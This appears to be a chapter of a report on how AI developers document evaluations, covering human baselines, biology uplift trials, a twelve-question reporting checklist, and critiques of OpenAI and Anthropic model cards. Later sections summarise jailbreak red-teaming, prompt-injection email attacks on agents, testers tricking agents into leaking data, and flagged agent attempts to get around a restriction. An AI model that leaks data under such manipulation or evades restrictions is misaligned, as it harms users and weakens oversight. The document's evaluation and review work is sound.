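> "Eight testers, four of them physicians and four experienced in testing language models, each spent 20 hours on the release version. All safeguards were on for 12 of those hours, and the content filters were off for the other eight. The testers could use the public chat interface but not the model's internals. They pursued 60 harmful goals and made 40 attempts at each. An attempt succeeded if two physicians outside the team agreed that following the response could cause serious harm. Nobody stopped early. The testers achieved 7 of the 60 goals at least once (12%), with 19 successes in 2,400 attempts (0.8%). They achieved two of the 7 with all safeguards on. This was our only round, and we have not yet fixed the problems it found."

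### What a human baseline must state

A human baseline makes a model's score meaningful only if readers know what tasks the people were given and under what conditions. For *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 baselines using a checklist for how baselines are designed, carried out and reported, which they based on research on measurement and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI.

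A later audit, *HumanVQA* (2026), examined reports on 101 tests of models that interpret images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline and 47 gave a score for it, but only one stated a time limit for participants. Only one gave the screen resolution, which could matter if the answer depends on a small detail in a picture.

Under STREAM, a developer gets partial credit for a human baseline if it states how many people took part, their expertise, their score, how much time they were allowed and which resources they could use. For full credit, it must also report how people were recruited, what incentives they had, how much time they actually spent, the uncertainty of the score, and any important difference between the test they took and the model's. A developer without a baseline should explain why one would be impractical or uninformative and offer another point of comparison, such as the scores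 of earlier models.

Suppose the health model's developer wants to claim that its model performs "above expert level". The model answered 72% of all 1,000 questions correctly. The developer could have recruited any of these panels:

| Experts | Time per question | Tools | Pay | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten general practitioners | 2 minutes | None | Flat fee | 66% |
| The same kind of general practitioner | 15 minutes | Medical references | Flat fee | 75% |
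| Ten specialists, each answering only in their own field | 15 minutes | Medical references | Hourly rate plus a bonus for accuracy | 84% |

The model is above "expert level" in the first row and below it in the other two. All three rows are correct, but the first may resemble a hurried consultation, while the third is a better guide to the best advice a patient could get. A developer that publishes only "physicians scored 66%" hides the choice of baseline on which its claim depends.

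Even the first comparison is uncertain. If the ten practitioners' scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin of error around their average would be about 6 points, as large as the model's lead. The best practitioner would probably have scored about 78%, so "above the average expert" would be more accurate than "above experts".

The developer could also make the model look better by scoring it only on the questions it answered. The specialists had to answer every question and got 84% right, while the model could decline its 200 hardest questions and was right on 90% of those it answered. The same rule for skipped questions should apply to both.

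SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 shows how a ranking can mislead. It placed the model in the "100th percentile" on four tests, meaning that the model outscored every expert who took them. But SecureBio discloses that experts often answered only some of the questions. A chart caption gives an exception on one test, where the model did not outperform an expert who had answered only two questions, both in their own field. Without partial credit, an expert with two answers can score only 0%, 50% or 100%, so a percentile that counts that expert the same as one who answered fifty isn't very informative. It would be fairer to compare the model with each expert on the questions that expert answered, and to publish the number of questions.

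### Following participants through an uplift study

An uplift study needs a comparison group because people may do well or badly for reasons unrelated to the model. The control group does the same tasks without the model, usually with ordinary internet access. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the most motivated participants all end up in one group. The researchers should also name a primary outcome in advance, the one result that will test their main claim.

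*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology. Over eight weeks in 2025, novices worked alone on five laboratory tasks. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading AI models with some safeguards off. The primary outcome was completing three core tasks. An independent statistician handled the random assignment, and assessors didn't know who had used AI. Participants knew which group they were in because there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot.

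CONSORT's flow diagram is a good template for reporting such a trial. It shows how many people researchers assessed and excluded, how many they assigned to each group, how many dropped out and how many they analysed. Hong and colleagues published one, and a short table can hold its main numbers along with the trial's primary result.

| Stage | AI group | Internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned | 77 | 76 |
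| Left early or attended too few sessions | 13 | 12 |
| Attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 64 | 64 |
| In the main analysis | 77 | 76 |
| Achieved the primary outcome | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The main analysis counted the 25 people who left or missed too many sessions as not having finished. This is cautious, because drop-outs may differ from those who stay. If the AI model frustrated weak participants into quitting, analyzing only those who stayed would make it look more helpful than it was.

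One secondary result depended on how the analysis handled drop-outs. On one task, 53 of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 in the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.059). Among people with good attendance, 51 of 64 in the AI group and 40 of 64 in the control group succeeded, and the difference was significant (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues report both analyses. A developer that published only one could choose whether its trial appeared to find an effect.

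The researchers also disclose several facts that a less careful report might omit. Four people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group, so the training can't explain a difference between the groups. The AI group gained access to two newly released models late in the study. The researchers also lowered the success threshold for one task after the study ended, but before they knew who had been in which group.

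The appendix of STREAM gives preliminary advice on reporting uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It refers developers to CONSORT for the general requirements and adds some specific to AI. Developers should explain how they chose the task, what "novice" meant in practice, how much AI training and experience participants had, which models they used and whether safeguards were on. They should also report how they kept the control group from using AI, which is getting harder as search engines build AI in.

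McCaslin and colleagues point out that the people a misuse test is meant to represent may be highly motivated, which is a reason to pay participants bonuses for success. But bonuses also give control participants a reason to cheat by using a chatbot. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) paid most of the participants doing written tasks by the hour, without performance incentives. They could therefore argue that these participants had little reason to cheat, but the participants also had less reason to persist. Either payment method is defensible if the report discloses it.

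### The published trials

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The table lists some of these studies, and the results for the two largest come from the original studies.

| Study | Participants | Design | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Controlled trial with three groups | No significant uplift |
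| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Controlled laboratory trial | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10, five per group | Randomised laboratory trial | Trend in favour of the AI group |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Randomised laboratory trial | Completion 0.79 times the control rate (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer-based tasks, with and without AI | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |

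The comparison also lists a controlled trial of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, with uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. It classifies these ratios as descriptive, so they do not establish a difference between the two models.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well people answered difficult questions at a computer, while Hong and colleagues tested whether people could make an experiment work by hand, so their seemingly contradictory results can both be true. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work. The earlier RAND and OpenAI studies that Hong and colleagues cite tested planning and information-gathering in writing, so they can't settle whether AI helps people do laboratory work.

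The designs also differ in quality. Ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern, and the other 47 typically did one task under one condition. Alternation lets researchers compare each person's results with and without AI, but what someone learns in one condition can carry over to the next. The researchers disclose that some participants found questions from two of the tests online, and that AI use outside the study's platform could not be ruled out.

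Published trials are also an incomplete sample. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and discussed 16 studies with them. Nine of the studies had been published, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to publish the other three because of security or commercial concerns. Even published studies often leave out important details of their methods. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds that Anthropic's trials of uplift in biology are not standardised and that outsiders cannot replicate them.

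### Why a small trial cannot show safety

Suppose one of ten people succeeds at a dangerous task without AI, and four of another ten succeed with it. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.30), because chance could easily produce it in groups this small. Even if AI really raised the success rate from 10% to 40%, a trial of this size would have only about a 15% chance of detecting a significant effect, so the most likely result would be "no significant uplift" even though the model was dangerous.

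The median can also hide the danger, because a group of ten can have a median score of zero even if four people succeed. Those four matter most in a misuse test, since an attack needs only one capable person. Developers should therefore report how many people succeeded in each group, as well as any average.

Larger trials can also be underpowered. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only about 6% of participants did. With so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the control group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the result is compatible with AI hindering participants, making no difference, or helping them considerably.

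Other results in the trial suggest that AI helped modestly. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A statistical model pooling all the tasks estimated that AI would make success 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the primary outcome. It is still better evidence than just reporting that the difference was not significant.

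*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study, argues that uplift researchers should not seek statistical power. It recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Detailed descriptions can show where a model helps. But developers make yes-or-no decisions about releases, and a description of eight or ten people can't support a claim that uplift is absent.

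*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for novel claims that AI has an effect. This is a sensible guard against exaggerated claims of benefit, but in a safety test it makes a real danger easier to miss, so a "not significant" result becomes even less reassuring.

A developer that wants to claim low uplift should instead decide in advance how much would be unacceptable, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that level. If the limit were a doubling of the completion rate, Hong and colleagues' result would not meet it, because their interval extends to 2.62.

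The claim would also apply only to the models and people in the trial. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the governance research centre GovAI, notes that rigorous long-term studies don't fit commercial release schedules. A developer may therefore have to rely on a trial of an older model, and its report should then name that model, give the trial's dates and explain why the result still holds for the new one.

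## Checking current model cards against the requirements

A developer would need several pages to meet all the requirements so far for a single claim. A reader checking one claim in a long model card needs a shorter version.

### Twelve questions for a claim

The questions below apply to one claim at a time, because a developer can document one test well and another badly. Each question is only about whether the report gives a fact. The last column lists answers that sound informative but are insufficient.

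| Subject | Does the report state... | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | what the developer counted, and how the counts became the score? | "90% accurate" |
| Cases | where the cases came from, and how many there were? | "Challenging prompts" |
| Undecided cases | how refusals, unjudged answers and dropped cases affected the score? | A percentage with no denominator |
| Rules in advance | whether the developer fixed the scoring rules and pass mark before it saw results? | A pass mark with no date |
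| Evaluators | who they were, how many there were, and their ties to the developer? | "Physicians" |
| Answer key | who wrote the key or set the standard? | "Expert-validated" |
| Evaluators' knowledge | what they knew about the source of the answers and the result the developer wanted? | "Blind grading" |
| Agreement | how many people judged each case, how far they agreed, and how their grades became one? | "High agreement" |
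| Automated grader | which model graded, if one did, and how its grades compared with people's on this test? | A comparison from another test |
| Effort | the time, tools and incentives of anyone who attacked the model or took the test? | "Extensive red teaming" |
| Uncertainty | the margin of error or, for a clean result, the highest failure rate still plausible? | "No failures observed" |
| Version | which version of the model the developer tested, and with which safeguards? | The product name |

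As with any reporting checklist, a developer can answer every question and still have weak evidence. Adding up the answers is misleading because one missing fact can matter more than the other eleven. For an accuracy claim, undecided cases are a good place to start, since changing only the rule for refusals lowered Claude Fable 5's score from 93% to 56% on one test. For a safety claim, better starting points are the definition of a failure, the rule for combining grades and the effort put into finding failures.

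Developers can use the list to check their own drafts. The health model's developer has written several hundred words about its accuracy test but hasn't stated how many physicians graded each answer, which version of the model they graded, or how often they agreed. Its agreement figures cover only the safety ratings.

### From a headline figure to the people behind it

A headline figure can be several steps away from anyone's judgement. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, reports a score of 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, the company's test of how well models help clinicians. A reader can trace that score back to human judgement in four steps.

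1. Undo any adjustment. The unadjusted score was 68.2. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and the answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction was about 3.5 points.
2. Find out who or what gave the grades. The card's section on health names no grader, human or automated.
3. Follow the citations until people appear. OpenAI cites its paper on HealthBench Professional for the details of the length adjustment. The card doesn't state who wrote the grading criteria, so a reader has to look for them in that paper.
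4. Read the change log. Its entry on the September correction gives neither the old scores nor the nature of the error, so someone who reads only the current card can't tell how much the scores moved.

On the original HealthBench, the first step, the length adjustment, changes which model looks best. Without it, GPT-6 Astra scores 56.9, behind two older models, GPT-5.6 Terra (58.7) and GPT-5.5 (58.4). With it, Astra scores 58.3, ahead of all the older models in the table, because its answers were shorter. The adjustment is reasonable, since a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the criteria. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both scores, the average lengths and the size of the penalty, because readers who saw only the adjusted scores would not have known that the ranking depended on the adjustment. It also warns that two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, gave answers shorter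 than those it had used to calibrate the penalty.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models communicate more clearly than earlier ones. That sentence omits the number of testers, what they compared, and whether they knew which model they were using. Unless the system card supplies those details, the claim is only an impression.

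### An audit of three reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro on STREAM, the checklist for chemical and biological tests. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped to write STREAM. The developers had published their reports before the checklist came out, so they weren't trying to satisfy it.

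Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Of these 23, eight were each met fully by at least one report, and another eight were met only partly. No report met the other seven, even partly. Those seven include giving an example question from the test, fully describing how the developer drew out the model's best performance, and stating which results would have overturned the developer's conclusions.

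The figure of 16 combines the best practice found anywhere in the three reports, and individual tests generally scored much lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues think these gaps are easy to close because a developer could often copy what a competitor already does. For example, all three companies used a version of the same virology test, but only Google gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

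Scores on that test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory problems, can also depend heavily on the answer format. OpenAI had o3 pick a single correct answer to each question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which built the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format probably hid this difference because both models had come close to the highest score it allowed. A reader of OpenAI's report could have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

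OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so this was hardly negligence. But OpenAI did not warn readers how the format could affect the scores, although it gave such a warning for ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended.

Reed and colleagues also redrew Google's chart with human scores added. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others, which is far more alarming than Google's own comparison with earlier Gemini models. They acknowledge in the caption that the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did, so the chart overstates the model's performance relative to the experts on that test.

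Their third case, from Anthropic's report, is a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers can't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan. One example, with the dangerous details removed, would have made this clear.

Two of the three analysts independently scored most of the tests, but only one made the initial assessment of Google's report. All three then met to settle differences, by majority vote when they could not agree. They also sent their verdicts to the companies and considered objections. The paper does not report how often the analysts agreed, though STREAM asks developers to report this for their graders. Separate files give the reasons for each verdict, including the verdicts on human graders.

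The sample was not typical of the industry, because Reed and colleagues picked reports that were among the most detailed of their time, while some other companies had published no report for their flagship models. The audit also excluded red teaming and uplift studies, where human effort matters most.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave AI developers an average score of 40 out of 100. The index covers subjects such as training data and computing power as well as evaluation, so a company's total can't show whether people graded a particular test well.

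### Expert scores as a pass mark

OpenAI's reporting on biology has improved since the o3 report. For GPT-6 Astra, it used SecureBio's recommended format for the virology test and published a pass mark for each of its four main biological tests, all derived from the performance of human experts. It also reported each score twice, first counting refusals as failures and then as successes. Readers can use those two figures to calculate the score with refusals excluded.

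| Test | Experts | Pass mark | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 19 scientists with doctorates | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | Number not given | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 scientists with doctorates | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

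The way refusals are scored doesn't affect whether the model passes three of the tests, but it decides the result on the test of tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people rarely write down. The published percentages imply that the model answered 38 of the 60 questions on that test correctly, got 6 wrong and refused 16. A developer that counted refusals as failures could have reported that the model was well below the experts. OpenAI instead used the cautious rule and explained why. SecureBio, which tested the model separately, left refused questions out of its percentages, so its virology score of 57.8% and OpenAI's 63.1% come from different scoring rules as well as different test runs.

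For three of the tests, OpenAI set the pass mark at the 80th percentile of expert scores. With twelve experts, that is roughly the third-best score, so replacing one or two participants could move it noticeably. For the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI set the mark by taking the experts' most common answer to each question and counting how many of those answers were right. A group's most common answers are usually right more often than a typical member's, so this is a stricter standard than the average expert's score.

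Two developers can also set different thresholds from the same data. Anthropic's threshold for a notable virology score is the experts' average, 22.1%, while OpenAI's pass mark is 31%. The newest models have passed both, but a model that scored 25% would have passed Anthropic's threshold and not OpenAI's.

OpenAI's text does not report time limits, permitted tools or pay for any of the four groups of experts. The health model's three panels showed that conditions like these can determine whether a model is above or below "expert level".

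OpenAI also doesn't explain how it combines the four results into a verdict. GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four tests when refusals counted as successes, and OpenAI placed it in the "High" risk category for biology. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each passed only two, based on the scores OpenAI published, and OpenAI put both in the same category. Erring on the side of caution is sensible, but readers still can't tell what combination of results would have led to a lower rating. Reed and colleagues found this information in none of the 2025 reports.

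### Human judgement in less obvious places

Some of the human evidence in the GPT-6 Astra card is easy to miss because nobody in it has the title of grader.

One kind comes from ordinary users. OpenAI tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that the error rates will be much higher than in normal use. The selection may also bias the comparison against any model whose own errors put conversations in the set. OpenAI doesn't state whether GPT-5.6 Sol was one of those models.

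OpenAI also relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts to set thresholds for three newer biological tests. It calls these thresholds preliminary and difficult to set. The card doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, so readers can't tell whether, for example, half of them wanted a much lower threshold. This matters because how far the model appears to be from danger depends on their answers.

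Staff can also overrule an automated grader. In September OpenAI added results for "dots", agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and keep working for long periods. In each of two tests, the automated grader flagged one sample for an attempt to get around a restriction. Someone at OpenAI reviewed both samples and judged them false alarms. That may well be right, and disclosing the flags is better than silently removing them. But reviewing only flagged samples can only lower the reported failure rate. OpenAI would have had to review some unflagged samples to find out whether the grader had missed real attempts, and it doesn't mention doing so.

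### What the red teamers did

OpenAI hired four private companies to look for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra and reports that none of them found one that met its criteria. To count, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid, and it could not make the model much worse at the task. The second condition makes sense, since an attack that leaves the model useless poses little danger.

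The card describes the companies' access well. Testers could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them, which ordinary users can't, so a clean result is more meaningful. The companies had worked with OpenAI on several earlier models, which gave them time to learn its systems but also gives them a reason to want the next contract. The card leaves out the companies' names, the number of testers, the hours they worked and the number of attacks they tried, so readers can't tell how thorough the testing was.

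OpenAI does measure the computing time used in its automated red teaming. One part took an estimated 200,000 GPU hours, which OpenAI warns is only a partial count. These automated searches found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing software attacks, and OpenAI then added protections against them. A reader who saw only the result from the four companies might wrongly conclude that nobody had found any such jailbreaks.

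The same imbalance appears in the tests of dots. In one automated test, OpenAI sent the agents 50,000 simulated emails, 16,600 of them attacks, across 100 runs. In another, an attacking model refined its emails over 2,638 attempts. No attack succeeded in either test. Because emails within a run are related, it is safest to base an upper limit on the 100 runs, and the failure rate could still be as high as about 3% per run. The 2,638 attempts would lower the limit to about 0.1% if they were independent, but they came from only 100 chains of related attacks.

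People were better than the machines at finding weaknesses. Testers inside and outside OpenAI posed as colleagues and online services to trick the agents into leaking data. Many attempts failed, including all the reported attempts to send data from a company address to a Gmail account. But the testers found problems with sensitive disclosures and with how the agents asked for permission. OpenAI changed its policies and retested selected scenarios. It acknowledges that some vulnerabilities remain, but argues that exploiting them usually takes considerable preparation, plus either permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

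This is a frank account, and the human testing is more useful than the two clean automated results because the testers found something to fix. But the card gives exact counts only for the automated tests. Without the number of human testers, attempts and successes, readers can't judge how hard the remaining vulnerabilities are to find or compare these results with those in the next card.

OpenAI's account of a test by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, is a better example. It gives the number of attacks (1,810) and the number of attempts allowed per scenario. Attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Because both models were tested with the same number of attempts, the comparison avoids one of the main faults that Chouldechova and colleagues found in published attack success rates.

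### Three claims and twelve questions

The table applies the questions to three claims in the GPT-6 Astra card. "Not found" means the fact is absent from the card's text, though some charts may show a margin of error.

| Subject | 64.7 on HealthBench Professional | Above the 80th-percentile expert on TroubleshootingBench | No qualifying jailbreak found by four companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Partly: length penalty, but no criteria | Partly: pass mark, but no marking rule | Partly: two conditions, but no cut-offs |
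| Cases | Partly: type, but no number | Stated: 156 questions from 52 protocols | Partly: type of attack, but no number |
| Undecided cases | Not found | Stated: scores under two rules | Not found |
| Rules in advance | Partly: penalty comes from an earlier paper | Not found | Not found |
| Evaluators | Not found | Partly: 12 independent experts with doctorates | Partly: four experienced companies, unnamed |
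| Answer key | Not found | Stated: scientists, from their own protocols | Stated: OpenAI's policies |
| Evaluators' knowledge | Not found | Not found | Stated: which safeguards blocked them |
| Agreement | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Automated grader | Not found | Not found | Partly: a software benchmark, for cyber attacks only |
| Effort | Not applicable | Not found | Partly: access, but no hours or pay |
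| Uncertainty | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Version | Partly: model name | Partly: model name | Partly: safeguards on, but version not stated |

TroubleshootingBench has the best-documented questions of the three. Scientists in fields such as virology and genetics wrote up procedures they had used, changed several steps if a procedure came from a publication, and devised three realistic mistakes for each. Other experts then reviewed the questions. But the answers are free text, and the card doesn't state whether a person or a model marked them. If the marker was more generous to the model's fluent prose than to a scientist's terse notes, the comparison with experts would be unfair.

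The HealthBench Professional column understates what OpenAI has disclosed, because OpenAI describes the test in a separate paper and STREAM doesn't give credit for such papers. That rule is strict, but it makes sense for facts that can change between runs, such as the grader, which must be identified in the card because OpenAI could have used a different one this time. The card can leave the identity of the people who wrote the criteria to the paper, as long as it points readers there.

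Some omissions have good explanations. Naming the red-teaming companies could expose their staff to pressure, and publishing a full list of attacks would help attackers. But OpenAI could report the number of testers, the hours they worked and the share of answers on which two graders agreed without creating either risk.

Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 does better on two of the same points. Anthropic named its HealthBench grader and published every specialist's rating, and neither disclosure takes much space.

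Anthropic's change log for its June card also includes small corrections that help readers. Two days after publication, Anthropic added a note that the Center for AI Safety, an outside nonprofit, had contributed to its virology evaluation. It also corrected three sets of figures labeled with the wrong model name. Mythos and Fable have different safeguards, so the wrong label could have misled readers about which safeguards were active.

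The verdicts in the table come from a single reading of one card, not a formal audit. Reed and colleagues' procedure had safeguards that this reading lacks, such as a second analyst for most tests and a chance for the developers to object. Another reader could reasonably change some of the "partly" verdicts. The finding that agreement figures are missing is harder to dispute, since the text contains none for any of the three claims.

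Formal audits also struggle to keep up. Reed and colleagues published theirs in October 2025, three to six months after the reports it covers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 only ten weeks after Fable 5.1. Independent reviewers work faster, but they don't necessarily look for the same things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the new system card within two days of the models' release and explained that, after so many cards, he focuses on what is new. That is a sensible way to read a long document, but it can miss facts that developers leave out of every card. A reader who records the answers to the twelve questions for each card can notice both the facts that are always missing and those that a developer has stopped publishing.

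## Confirming results that cannot be published

A reader can find answers to all twelve questions in a model report and still have only the developer's word that they are true. The health model's developer could have written all its disclosures without hiring any physicians. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in the most advanced systems, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Public documents also rarely show whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

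### What has to stay private

Test questions about making pathogens could help someone make one. Harmless questions may also need to stay secret, since a model trained on them will score well without being any better. The health model's questions came from users, who may have described their illnesses in enough detail for a neighbour to recognise them. Its graders need anonymity too. Companies also have trade secrets, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples.

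These are good reasons to withhold test items, names and training details, but not the number of graders, their level of agreement or the adjudication rule.

### Five ways to check

The remedies below run from the weakest to the strongest.

| Remedy | What it would confirm about the health model | What readers would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted examples | What the questions were like, and how strictly the physicians marked | The totals |
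| Attestation | That the records exist and match the published numbers | Whether the grades were right |
| Controlled review | That the methods and records support the claim | Most individual grades |
| Regrading a sample | How often other physicians reach the same grades | Whether the questions were fair, and whether the answers came from the released model |
| Full repeat | Whether new graders, new questions and a new run give a similar score | Whether the score holds for later versions |

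For the first remedy, the developer could publish 20 answers with the personal details changed, along with each grade and the reason for it. An outsider should draw the answers at random, because a developer will be tempted to choose flattering ones. Even a random sample of 20 can't confirm the 90% figure, because a model that is right only 80% of the time would get at least 18 out of 20 right about a fifth of the time.

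An attestation is a signed public statement in which an independent party confirms that it has seen withheld evidence and reports what it found. Much of the work for the health model needs no medical knowledge. Someone has to count the grades, check the twelve physicians' licences and contracts, and confirm that the analysis plan predates the results. The statement should list what the signatory examined, since "we reviewed the evaluation" could mean that they saw only a slide presentation.

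METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did something similar for Anthropic when it reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It read the original and assessed the five redactions in the public version. It considered their scope, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether they fairly balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether any hidden passage was material to METR's own disagreements with the report. The last judgment is especially useful to outsiders because it suggests whether the missing text could change their minds. In an earlier, less informative exercise, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions on which its assessment would depend, but could not publish the responses with its review.

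In a controlled review, outsiders read the confidential evidence and judge whether it supports the claim. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 in this way. The report discussed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, and its argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public report, and it asked the company more than two dozen questions. After this exchange, METR expected Anthropic to change the public report.

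Reviewers can also catch wording that is technically accurate but misleading. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which readers could not have learned from the public report.

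Regrading is the first remedy that tests the grades themselves. Suppose outside physicians, blinded like the first panel, regrade all 60 of the health model's "incorrect" answers and a random 150 of its 720 "correct" ones. They decide that 5 of the 60 were right and that 6 of the 150 (4%) were wrong. If the same share of all 720 was wrong, about 29 answers lose their "correct" grade while 5 gain it, and accuracy falls from 90% to about 87%. Because 6 is a small count, the share could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 8.5%, which puts accuracy between about 83% and 89%. The claim of "more than 85%" is therefore no longer secure. The second panel may also be wrong, so the two panels should discuss the answers on which they differ, and the developer should publish both sets of counts.

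In a full repeat, outsiders recruit their own physicians, draw fresh questions and run the released model themselves, so they do not depend on the developer's records. OpenAI has commissioned something close to this for dangerous capabilities. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to test for deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other things. Agreement between different methods is strong evidence for a conclusion. But if the results disagree, it is hard to tell whether the developer made a mistake or the outsiders measured something else, so a repeat should first follow the original protocol closely.

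### Limiting the claim when the evidence stays closed

Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed in 2026 that a developer who can't or won't allow any of the stronger checks should have to claim less. Under their proposal, which is for papers submitted to NeurIPS, authors would list every safety claim in an inventory, with the evidence needed to evaluate it and the level of disclosure they request. They would also state which version they tested, in what setting, with which components (such as scoring and monitoring) and with what uncertainty.

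| Level | When it applies | What authors provide | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, rubrics and version details, so that others can rerun the test | Whatever the results support |
| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is feasible | Private access for reviewers, with a public summary and reasons for redactions | A strong but qualified conclusion |
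| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim, and why neither other level is possible | Background only, and never that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

The health model's 90% result would need controlled review because the questions contain users' private details. If the developer also wrote 200 questions and released them with the answer key, it could make a public claim about the model's results on those. If hospitals had recorded no serious harm since the model's release but let nobody inspect their records, the developer could mention this as background but not as a reason to trust the model.

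For controlled review, a panel of five to seven people would publish a 200- to 500-word statement on whether the evidence is adequate. Academics with recent funding from a leading AI developer could not serve on the panel. A single specialist could review less hazardous material.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper whose authors claim that a model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts. The panel finds the claim adequately supported, with three caveats. One is that the automated grader disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the authors had not included this error in their threshold calculation. At that rate, the grader would differ from the human majority on about 192 of the 2,400 prompts. If the result was close to the threshold, this could reverse the conclusion, so the panel should arguably have asked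 for a calculation that included the error before approving the claim.

The larger weakness is that model cards don't go through NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most significant work there because they want the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of papers, but a company can still release a model supported only by its own card. But the rule about weaker claims doesn't depend on a conference. Developers could adopt it now, and readers can apply it to any card by treating uncheckable claims as background.

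### What outside assessors can see and publish

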